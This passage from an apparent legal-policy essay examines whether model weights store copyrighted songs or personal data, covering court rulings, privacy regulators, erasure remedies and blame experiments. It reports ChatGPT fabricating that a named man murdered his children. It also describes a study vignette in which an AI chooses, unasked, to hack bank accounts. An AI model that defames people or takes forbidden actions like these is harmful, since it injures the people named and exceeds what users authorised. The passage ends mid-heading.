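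The Wolters Kluwer commentary *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that all the evidence was about what ChatGPT could be induced to output, "plus some assumptions" about the parameters. That is an accurate description of the evidence, but we can soundly infer what the weights contain from an output if it is long enough and the prompt did not supply it. The inference is weaker for a single line of a chorus, which the model could plausibly have put together from common phrases.

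The court's own reasoning makes the remedy harder to defend. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* suggests OpenAI might comply by using filters and internal guidelines, and by obtaining licences or retraining for later versions. A filter would stop the model from reproducing the lyrics in its answers, but it wouldn't remove them from the weights if they are there. Only a licence, retraining or moving the model out of Germany would fully deal with the copy the court found.

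The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss firm MME (2026), and the case went to the Munich Higher Regional Court, which could refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when GEMA won most of a second case before the regional court, against the music generator Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that Suno may no longer reproduce certain songs or use them for training without permission. This ruling isn't final either. Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026) calls whether the AI stores the songs a central question in the case. The ban alone doesn't show whether it does, because a developer also makes ordinary copies of songs to train on them.

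### Getty's photographs in London

A week before the Munich ruling, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court in London decided a case about Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty Images accused Stability AI of training the model on millions of Getty's photographs. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that any training took place in the UK. It had also dropped its copyright claim about the model's outputs.

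The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in infringing copies that somebody else may have made. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) lists three requirements: somebody must have imported the model into the UK or dealt in it there, the model must be both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and the defendant must have known, or had reason to believe, that it was an infringing copy. A company that merely downloads a model into the UK could therefore have a defence based on what it knew. It would not normally have that defence if it were accused of making a copy itself.

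William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Getty did not contend that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. Getty relied on a provision that treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Because training involves copying photographs, Getty argued that making the model's weights in the UK would have infringed, whatever the weights contained.

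Smith accepted that an "article" could be intangible, so a model could qualify. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point contain a copy. She found that the weights did not "store an infringing copy" and were purely the product of "patterns and features" learned in training. On her reading, the weights were like an essay written by a student who had illegally photocopied a textbook and studied it. The photocopy infringes, but the essay is not a copy of the textbook merely because the student needed the photocopy to write it.

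That reading is plausible because the word "copy" would otherwise add very little to the statute. Getty's best reply is that the provision refers to how someone made the article, not to its contents. Smith herself granted permission to appeal, writing in the UK High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* that the question was one "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". The Court of Appeal heard the appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Smith's interpretation stands unless that court reverses it.

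### Exchanging the facts

Newspapers could easily report the two rulings as opposite answers to the same question. They rest on very different cases:

| | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *Getty Images v Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Lyrics of nine songs | Photographs |
| Evidence about the weights | The model produced the lyrics on request | None that the weights held any of the photographs in the claim |
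| Common ground | The lyrics were in the training data | The weights do not store the photographs |
| Statutory words | Reproduction "by any means and in any form" | "Infringing copy" |
| Result | The weights contain the lyrics | The weights are not an infringing copy |

Exchanging the facts of the two cases helps show how far the rulings conflict. If Getty had sued in Munich with the evidence it had in London, it would probably have lost on this point too, because the Munich court found memorisation by comparing outputs with originals, and Getty had no such comparison.

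How Smith would have ruled on GEMA's lyrics is harder to predict. She might have held that weights from which anyone can obtain a whole song store a copy of it. But she contrasted storing a work with being the product of learned patterns, and a memorised song is also the product of learned patterns. If the two are mutually exclusive, no ordinary model could store anything it learned in training, and her reasoning would conflict with the Munich court's. Getty's concession meant she did not have to decide this.

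Evidence about images suggests that both descriptions can be true. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took captions from 350,000 of the most frequently repeated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each. Among the 175 million results, they found about a hundred near-copies, which shows that the same model can memorise one image and retain only general features of another. Smith also found a limited infringement of Getty's trade marks, because early versions of the model had produced images with its watermarks. A model would be expected to memorise a watermark that appears on millions of photographs.

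Until the appeals are over, hosting the weights of a model that can reproduce songs is risky in Germany under the Munich ruling. Importing them into the UK is safer, though Smith's judgment offers little protection if the model produces whole works on request.

### *Like Company v Google*

The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question for Germany and the rest of the Union, but it probably won't do so in its first case about generative AI, *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, complained that Google had used its articles to train the Gemini models and had reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. A Budapest court referred four questions, two of them about training.

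In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar advised the Court on 3 November to declare the questions about training inadmissible. He saw no evidence that Google had trained the models on Like Company's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The publishers' right covers "online use" of a press publication, and he thought training was not such a use. He still discussed training and the trained model hypothetically, but warned that some of his views on them were provisional. An advocate general's opinion does not bind the judges.

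The admissible questions were about retrieval from the web. An article that a program retrieves goes into the prompt, like Ms Ortiz's address in the customer files, and does not have to be in the weights. Szpunar concluded that using press articles this way can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) called this a setback for Google, which it may well be. But a judgment that followed his conclusion would not decide whether GEMA's lyrics are in OpenAI's weights.

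### What American courts have assumed

The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is "fixed". A work is fixed if its embodiment is "sufficiently permanent or stable" for someone to perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. A model's weights on a hard disk are stable, and a reader can use a machine to get the text out, so the definition might well cover a book that the model has memorised.

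Lemley and Cooper point out a drafting flaw in the act, which treats a work as fixed only when its embodiment is made "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, this definition means that a pirated book is not a copy and that nobody could ever infringe by making one. Courts have sensibly ignored this, but a lawyer who argues about weights from the plain meaning of "fixed" is relying on a definition that does not work as written even for paper copies.

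In a 2025 report, the Copyright Office argued that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so any protected expression they retain is a fixed copy. It did not say that every model is a copy of everything in its training data. Lemley and Cooper note that the Office cited no case for its view, and the report does not bind courts.

American judges have made different assumptions about what models hold, without deciding the point. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup assumed that the models retained "compressed" copies of the claimants' books. He still held that training was fair use, and the claimants had not alleged that any infringing text reached users. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), the evidence was that nobody could get more than about 50 words of the claimants' books out of Llama. That is compatible with the Harry Potter result, because J. K. Rowling was not a claimant. In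 *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), a judge let artists pursue a claim that Stable Diffusion contained their works as mathematical representations, but he was deciding only whether the case could continue.

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this result unsatisfying as policy. The test seems reasonable in protecting a developer whose model reproduces a book once in 10,000 attempts, but what counts as straightforward can change when somebody invents a better extraction method. A model could then be found to contain a copy of a novel five years after its release, even though its weights had not changed.

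### "Stores", "learns" and "patterns"

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, give the fullest argument that memorised works are in the model. They accept that much of what a model does is generalisation, not memorisation. But they argue that if a model produces a long passage of a book that the user did not supply, the passage can only have come from the weights, so the model had already memorised it. They conclude that a model that has memorised a work is a "copy" of it in the legal sense.

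On this account, "stores" is accurate for *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in Llama 3.1 70B, because a user can get the text back. The word is misleading if it suggests a folder with a file for each book. It is also wrong to say that a model stores everything in its training data. Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, said in 2022 that the company had squeezed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, far too little to hold a photograph, although claimants have quoted his statement as an admission. The figure is an average, so the model could still hold a few images in detail and almost nothing of the rest. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare a model to a compressed picture that is blurry in most places and sharp in some.

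Saying that a model "learns" a song describes it as an agent, and this favours developers because it suggests that the model is like a pianist who knows the song by heart. The pianist has not infringed copyright, because the law does not treat her brain as a copy, while a recording of the song on her phone is one. But engineers use "learn" for any adjustment of the weights that reduces the loss, including adjustments that end with the model reciting the song, so the word can't settle whether the model is more like the pianist or the phone.

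It is true that a model stores patterns, but that description is too general to decide a case. English adjectives usually coming before nouns is a pattern, and so is one sentence following another in a particular novel. A model that has learned enough of the novel's sequence contains the novel. Smith's phrase "patterns and features" fairly describes how Stable Diffusion represents most photographs, but it would describe how a model represents GEMA's lyrics equally well, so it cannot justify treating the photographs and the lyrics differently.

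Okoń reports in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* that most German and international scholars treat memorisation as reproduction, but that Leistner and Antoine disagree because nobody can identify a specific work within the parameters. Nobody can point to a sentence on an encrypted disk either, yet a court would hardly doubt that the disk contained a novel if entering a password produced it. The objection is stronger when a court considers remedies, because the disk's owner can delete the novel, while a developer who removes one song from a model risks changing how it handles others.

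Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) compare extraction with brain scans in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*. A scan may contain information about the picture a person is looking at, but other software must reconstruct a recognisable image from it. They argue that extraction likewise depends so much on prompts and prior knowledge that it is poor evidence of what is in the model. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate reconstruction, since the model under test produces the text itself. Their reply is convincing when a one-sentence prompt yields hundreds of pages, because the prompt could not have contained them. Haviv and colleagues' objection is stronger when an expert supplies half of a short passage, tries thousands of prompts and presents only the best result. The expert can answer it by running the same procedure on similar texts that were not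 in the training data and reporting how often it reproduces them.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on an intellectual-property blog, makes a legal rather than technical criticism. It argues that the Munich court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" by treating statistical representations as fixed copies. Even if Cooper and Grimmelmann are right about what the weights encode, a legislature could still limit copyright to a model's answers. Developers would then not be liable for text that no user sees, but songwriters would have no claim against a company that publishes weights from which anyone with a computer can privately extract their songs.

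### Writing a test into the rule

A drafter could avoid all three words by putting the measurement into the rule:

> A model contains a passage if, when given the 50 tokens before the passage, it has at least a 50 per cent chance of reproducing the passage nearly verbatim within 100 attempts. For this test, the model is run without an output filter and at the developer's recommended settings.

The model must have about a 0.7 per cent chance of reproducing the passage on each attempt. An exact copy of 50 tokens would narrowly fail if the model gave each correct token a probability of 0.90, and would pass at 0.91. Any threshold produces close cases, but the parties would know in advance what to measure. The rule would cover most of *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B but, on the published results, not *Sandman Slim*. It would not cover any of Getty's photographs either, because images would need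 a separate measure of similarity.

One weakness of the draft is that a developer could recommend unusually random settings to pass, so a regulator might have to set them instead. Another is that it treats a model on a company's own servers like one that anybody can download. The company can limit a customer's attempts and block the answer, but someone who has downloaded the weights can remove the filter, choose any settings and make 100,000 attempts overnight. The limit of 100 attempts is therefore probably too generous to a developer that publishes its weights.

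## Deciding whether a model retains personal data

The draft test for copyrighted passages would not help Ms Ortiz, whose home address a chatbot printed. The test measures runs of 50 tokens, and an address may take only ten. Short facts are also easier to guess correctly. A model that guesses birthdays at random will be right about once in 365 attempts.

Her claim depends on privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", in any format, but not anonymous information. A company that decides why and how to use personal data is a "controller". It needs a legal basis for holding the data and must answer requests to see, correct or delete it. A business that downloads a model's weights may become a controller if they contain personal data. It can store anonymous weights without considering the GDPR.

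### Mia Müller and the word fragments

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data. In its example, "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), a program splits the name into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". In training, the model learns that "Mü" is followed more often by "ller" than by "he", which would make *Mühe* ("effort"). The authority regards this as a fact about German, not about Mia Müller. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but unlike a token, each of those points to a particular person or their property.

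This is true of the fragments, but it is also true of the letters in an email, because in both cases the information is in the order. If a model gives "gelogen" a high probability after "Mia Müller hat" and a low one after other names, it has probably retained something about her. The authority also says that training strips out concrete details, which is hard to reconcile with a model that can produce nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel.

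The Hamburg authority's other argument is stronger. The Court of Justice counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort. Extracting personal data takes expertise, may break German criminal law, and usually requires the original training data to check that an answer is real. One research team ran 25 million queries for $200, but the authority replies that this figure leaves out the researchers' time and skill. These are reasons to think extraction is unlikely for a particular model at a particular time, but they can't show that no model ever stores personal data. Germany's federal commissioner has since taken a different position, stating in a press release that models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

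### An insignificant likelihood

In 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The board said no. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a regulator should accept that a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in the training data: that somebody extracts the person's data directly from the model, and that somebody obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident.

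The regulator has to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from the model, including their cost and the time they take. A model that anybody can download therefore needs more testing than one that only a company's employees can use. The developer has to supply the evidence, such as how it filtered the training data, whether it added random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, and how the model withstood attacks. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. If the documents are unconvincing, the regulator can find that the developer has failed to demonstrate compliance, even if the regulator hasn't extracted any data itself.

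The opinion gives no figure for "insignificant", but it rules out anonymity for any model designed to provide a particular person's data, such as one that imitates that person's voice.

### California's list of formats

California's legislature approached the problem by listing the formats in which personal information can exist. The list in AB 1008, which amends the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), runs from paper documents and vinyl records to compressed files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Francis, Do and Gray's *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* reports that Governor Newsom signed the bill on 28 September 2024, and EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup* gives its effective date as 1 January 2025.

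An earlier version listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" instead. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), industry groups objected that weights are mathematical values with no personal data in them, and that companies could not carry out deletion requests. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, compared a language model to a .zip file. A business could compress its customers' details into a model and sell it, and she thought the act should treat that like selling a compressed spreadsheet. She still agreed to the new wording, but CCIA (2024), a trade association, called it "inaccurate and misleading" and complained that the bill did not define AI systems.

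The new wording avoids the dispute about weights, but it no longer identifies where the information is. An address could be in a connected database instead of the weights. "Capable" also sets no minimum likelihood. A program that prints random digits is capable of outputting anybody's phone number, so a court would presumably have to add a threshold.

### One model under three tests

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model whose training text included Ms Ortiz's address on 60 web pages and Mr Lund's on one. Testers switch off web search and ask the model for each address 1,000 times. It gives Ms Ortiz's correct address 40 times and doesn't give any single wrong address for her more than three times. It never gives Mr Lund's correct address.

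| Test | Ms Ortiz's address | Mr Lund's address |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg paper | Not in the weights, though an answer that prints it is personal data | Not in the weights |
| Opinion 28/2024 | Obtainable, so the model is not anonymous | Unproven, but the model is still not anonymous |
| AB 1008 | Covered, unless it is "publicly available" | Unproven |

Ms Ortiz's result weakens one of Hamburg's objections. A stranger can pick out her address without the training data, because it appears in the model's answers far more often than any other address. Asking a thousand short questions is also cheap, so a regulator applying the EDPB's test could hardly call the likelihood of extracting it insignificant.

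It is less clear whether the model has retained Mr Lund's address. If one person's address can be obtained from the model, the whole model is not anonymous, but that does not mean it has retained everyone's. A different prompt might still produce his. A regulator could reasonably require the developer to try harder to extract it, since the developer has the training text and knows what to look for.

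In California, the main obstacle for Ms Ortiz may be the CCPA's exclusion for public information, which is not specific to AI. The act does not cover information that a business reasonably believes she or widely distributed media lawfully made available to the public. Bauer-Kahan's bill would originally have removed this exclusion for data that companies gather by automated scraping, but she dropped that part. Much of what a model learns about people from the web could therefore fall outside the act, even if the model's weights contain it.

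### Identifiable to whom?

The law firm VISCHER (2024) argues that the prompt is the means of identification, so whether a model retains personal data depends on how a company uses it. If a factory uses the published weights only to summarise machine manuals, nobody there is likely to ask where a particular person lives, so on this view the factory would not be holding personal data in the model.

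A ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union gives this view some support. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so Deloitte could not tell who had written them without further information. The court's press release on *EDPS v SRB*, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person". The comments could be personal data for the SRB but not for Deloitte. However, whether the SRB had to tell the commenters who would receive their data depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

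By analogy, the factory might be able to treat the weights as anonymous even if the developer cannot. The developer could not use the factory's position to avoid telling people that it had collected their data. The analogy is weak, though, because Deloitte lacked the information that linked comments to names, whereas the factory needs only to type "Ortiz". Only a lack of interest stops the factory from doing so, and the EDPB tells regulators to consider unintended uses as well.

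The Court also held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who expressed it. Hamburg's claim that the weights contain nothing "relating" to a person is therefore harder to defend if the model has memorised a forum post she signed.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a relative approach to personal data to the GDPR. Under this approach, information would not be personal data for one company merely because another could identify the person. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported the change. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed it. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal* quotes their view that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

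National governments agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data and that the European Parliament had not yet settled its own position. A Council working paper proposed instead to move the language about "means reasonably likely to be used" from the GDPR's recitals into an article.

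Another part of the governments' text could matter more to AI developers. The privacy group noyb, which campaigns against the proposal, says this part would make the use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful in general, by presuming that a company's interest outweighs people's rights. If that became law, developers would have less to fear from a finding that their weights contain personal data, though they would still have to deal with individual requests.

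### Access, correction and erasure

If the weights contain Ms Ortiz's address, she can ask the developer for a copy of the data it holds about her. An engineer can search a database for her name, but can only prompt the model and collect its answers. Some of the answers will be made up, and nobody may ever think of the prompt that would produce another fact about her. If the developer has kept the training text, it could at least search that text and test the model on whatever it finds.

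Correcting or erasing data in the weights is just as hard. On Hamburg's view, she can make all three requests about prompts and answers, but not about the model.

Staff at California's privacy agency took a broader view of AB 1008. Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, advised the agency that existing rights of access, deletion and correction apply to personal information in AI systems. However, the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes the right to deletion as covering only information that a business collected from the consumer. The developer took Ms Ortiz's address from other people's web pages, so she might be unable to have it deleted even if the act treats it as personal information.

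### When the training was unlawful

Suppose a regulator finds that the developer had no legal basis for using the addresses. In Hamburg's view, this does not affect a retailer that later uses the model, because the retailer receives no personal data with it. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

- If the developer runs the model and the data is still in it, an order to delete the data would in principle also prevent its further use. The unlawful training also counts against any claim that the developer's interests justify running the model.
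- If another company runs the model and the data is still in it, the regulator should consider whether that company made appropriate checks first. It could hardly overlook a published finding by a court or regulator.
- If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach should not affect later use. The regulator can still penalise the training.

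The retailer's duty to check works much like constructive knowledge. The retailer cannot rely on never having asked where the model came from, although the EDPB would expect less checking where the risk to people is low. The rule for anonymous models gives a developer that broke the law a strong reason to show that nobody can extract personal data from its model, so the evidence for anonymity needs close scrutiny.

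### The cases against OpenAI

The Italian regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 and later found violations of the GDPR, as *Generative AI and data protection* recounts. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for telling people too little about it. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Even if the fine had stood, it would not have settled whether the model's weights contain personal data, because a company can misuse such data in training even if the model retains none of it.

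The noyb complaints concern false statements. In April 2024 noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block answers about the person, including accurate ones. In March 2025 noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had described as the convicted murderer of two of his children. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number of children.

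"Retains" is probably the wrong word for the murder story, since there is no reason to think that any training document contained it. The model may have retained the home town and made up the rest. Holmen does not need to show that the model retained the story, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and an answer that names him is personal data even on Hamburg's view. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI connected it to web search. That did not necessarily change the weights, and noyb objected that they might still contain the false information.

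### Filters, retraining, unlearning and deletion

An output filter compares each answer with a list and blocks matches. It takes effect within hours but, like a filter for song lyrics, leaves the weights unchanged. To block Ms Ortiz's address, the company also has to keep a record of it. The EDPB accepts that filters make it harder to obtain data through queries, but notes that they may not reduce the risk of direct extraction.

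Retraining without the address is the most reliable way to remove it. The developer has to find all 60 pages, including any that spell the street differently, and then pay for another training run. It could not retrain for every request, but it could collect the requests and leave out all the data they cover when it trains the next version.

Machine unlearning tries to remove information from an existing model. A simple method reverses the usual training step for the unwanted text, so that each weight moves in the direction that increases the loss:

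w ← w + η × ∂L/∂w

The developer usually continues ordinary training on other text at the same time, to stop the model from getting worse at everything else.

Information that a model has supposedly unlearned can often be recovered. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models still had 21 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. When the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits each, a routine way to make a model smaller, the figure rose to 83 per cent. They attribute the rise to unlearning having changed the weights so little that rounding reversed many of the changes. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Shengyuan Hu and colleagues found that further training on general facts about Harry Potter could make a model reproduce passages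 it had supposedly unlearned.

Bruce Lee and colleagues report a more promising result in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They made a model unlearn the information, damaged a copy of it with random noise, and trained the copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The copy resisted relearning about as well as a model trained without the information from the start, and took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. Their models were small, so the figure may differ for a commercial one. For now, a regulator should not accept an unlearned model based only on its ordinary answers. The developer should repeat the extraction tests after rounding the weights and after further training on related text.

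Regulators can also order a company to delete a model, and the EDPB lists this among the possible measures if it is proportionate. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' photographs. Deleting the model behind a general chatbot with millions of users because of one address would be disproportionate.

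| Remedy | Is the address still in the weights? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Yes | Useless against someone who has the weights |
| Retraining | No, if the developer found every copy | Cost |
| Unlearning | Often, in a form that others can recover | Ordinary tests may miss it |
| Deleting the model | No weights remain with the developer | Everybody loses the model |

None of these remedies affects copies of the old weights that other people have already downloaded.

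### Chat logs and saved memories

A company may have to keep data outside the weights even when users want it deleted. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Chats that users deleted still disappeared from their screens, but OpenAI had to keep copies for many users. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

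None of this concerned what the model had learned. A user who asked whether "ChatGPT" had forgotten her conversation could have received three true answers: the model had never stored it, her account no longer showed it, and the company still had it. Requiring AI records to be kept for a minimum period would help a court establish an agent's aim, but it would reduce privacy in the same way.

Saved memories are another separate store. OpenAI tells users that deleting a chat does not delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. If Ms Ortiz mentioned her address in a chat, she may have to delete both the chat and the saved memory. A developer that trains on users' chats can also copy the address from a log into the weights of its next model, and deleting the log afterwards will not remove it from the weights.

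New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, defines them partly by whether they store information about users. To meet the definition, a system must simulate a sustained human relationship by "retaining information on prior interactions or user sessions and user preferences", asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue on personal matters. The operator of a companion must have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and must remind users that they are not talking to a human.

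Since a model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, "retaining" must refer to the whole system, including its logs and saved notes. An operator could argue that switching off saved memory takes its chatbot outside the definition, even if the chatbot remains just as affectionate within each conversation. A critic could reply that earlier messages in a long conversation are already "prior interactions". California's SB 243 instead refers to a chatbot's ability to sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions", without mentioning retention. This wording is vaguer, but harder to avoid by changing where the notes are stored.

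### Naming the place of storage

A privacy rule could avoid much of this uncertainty by dealing with each place separately:

> A provider that receives a valid request to erase personal data must, within 30 days, (a) delete the data from conversation logs, saved user notes and searchable databases, and tell the person which of these held it; (b) test, with search and saved notes switched off, whether somebody using reasonably likely means can obtain the data from the model's weights; and (c) if so, block the data from the system's answers and exclude it from the training of later versions. A provider may keep data that a court has ordered it to preserve, but only in separate storage and for that purpose.

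Ms Ortiz would learn whether her address was in a log, a note or a database, and the provider would have to delete it from each. The test in (b) would also find it in the weights. Mr Lund would probably learn only that the test had found nothing, so a regulator should specify how many prompts and attempts the test must include.

The block in (c) requires the provider to keep some record of the address. The provider could store a one-way code computed from the address instead of the address itself, though the block would then miss different spellings. A block is little use for published weights, so for those the rule would need to require the provider to stop distributing the version that failed the test.

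## Checking how the wording of a rule shifts blame

The draft erasure rule imposes its duties on "a provider", never on "the model". Many critics of AI policy recommend this kind of wording because they think that saying an AI decides, lies or goes rogue shifts blame away from companies. An opposing worry is that technical wording hides what happened. Both claims are partly about how readers react, and experiments can test that part.

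### One fire, two sets of verbs

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, asked 236 Stanford students to read about a restaurant fire. In one version, a diner called Mrs Smith "toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth". In the other, "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". On a scale from 1 to 7, students who read the first version gave her an average blame rating of 4.83, compared with 4.01 from those who read the second. On average, the first group also thought she should pay $935 of the $1,500 damage, while the second group thought she should pay $689.

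In a second study, 179 students also learned how much blame an independent panel had assigned to Mrs Smith. The panel's rating strongly affected how much the students made her pay, but the agentive version still added $153.

The third study used a famous event, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. The 589 participants read either that he "tore part of the bodice" or that "part of the bodice tore", and many also watched the video. Those who read the first version put 39 per cent of the blame on Timberlake and 34 per cent on chance, compared with 30 and 43 per cent among those who read the second. The wording did not affect the fine they chose for CBS, the broadcaster.

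Taking the actor out of the sentence moved blame to chance, so these results support distrust of flat wording at least as much as distrust of agentive wording. They don't show that naming one actor relieves another of responsibility, since CBS fared no better when Timberlake was the subject of the verbs.

The effect may depend on the language. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated the first two studies in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*. They found the same effects in English, but in Croatian they found a smaller effect on blame and none on financial liability. This matters for EU law, which has equal force in 24 languages.

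Records from real courts are harder to interpret. In trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, juries convicted in 76 per cent of cases whose records contain "broke it" and 70 per cent of those with "it broke". As Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledge, people may have used agentive verbs about guiltier defendants. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* supports that explanation with a later experiment, in which participants who thought an act was intentional were more likely to describe it with agentive verbs. The word "deceived" in an incident report may therefore reflect what the writer had already concluded.

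### Calling the AI an agent

For the critics' claim about AI to hold, agentive wording must both increase the blame people place on the system and reduce the blame they place on the company.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested two wordings with 122 students. Both versions described a chatbot, "Dr. A.I.", whose dangerous home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error". In the instrument version, the company had designed Dr. A.I., which had generated a recommendation. Students rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

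The company's average rating was 72 in the agent version and 69 in the instrument version, a slight difference in the opposite direction from what the critics claim. The AI's average ratings were about 50 and 49. Petersen and Almor nevertheless report that agentive wording reduced the company's responsibility, based on a statistical model that accounts for students' experience with AI. In such a model, the main figure can describe people at one level of experience instead of the average participant. The finding may be real, but it is too fragile to support a general claim that agentive language reduces companies' responsibility in people's eyes.

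A larger study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), analysed answers from 815 Americans. Most of them read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plain wording. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms, and answered questions about losing control of AI. The wording made little or no difference to either set of answers.

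This is evidence against both sides, because plain wording did not make readers less worried about losing control. But the result on responsibility is weaker than it looks. A separate group read openly alarming articles about AI, which changed their views on its social impact and on safety testing, but not on the responsibility of users or developers. One reading session may be too short to change opinions about responsibility, whatever the text. Participants also judged incidents that the reading had not described, whereas a juror hears loaded words about the event in dispute.

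### When the AI chooses the method

Facts about what a system did affect blame much more than the verbs used to describe it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies about an AI that hacks bank accounts. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, much as in Krook's pyramid scheme, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. If people respond this strongly to who chose the method, an accurate report that an agent chose it will shift blame toward the agent, even in plain language.

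People still judged humans more harshly for the same choice. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that the AI asked for money and a person decided to hack, the person received 94.

Blaming the AI did not necessarily reduce the blame on its developer, because participants rated each party on a separate scale and could blame everybody. Adding a careless developer to the story left the ratings for the AI largely unchanged but lowered those for the user. The user's blame also fell, from 50 to 28, when the story divided the AI into a language model and a tool that carried out its plans. The groups compared were recruited separately, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Still, it suggests that a mechanistic description with many components can also make a person seem less responsible.

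The evidence is mixed on whether seeing a mind in the system causes the shift. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which perceiving a mind in the AI led people to blame it more and the human less. But in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found at most a weak link (correlations of about 0.1) between how much fault people assigned to an AI and how much they credited everyday AI systems with planning or feelings.

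### Where the AI's share goes

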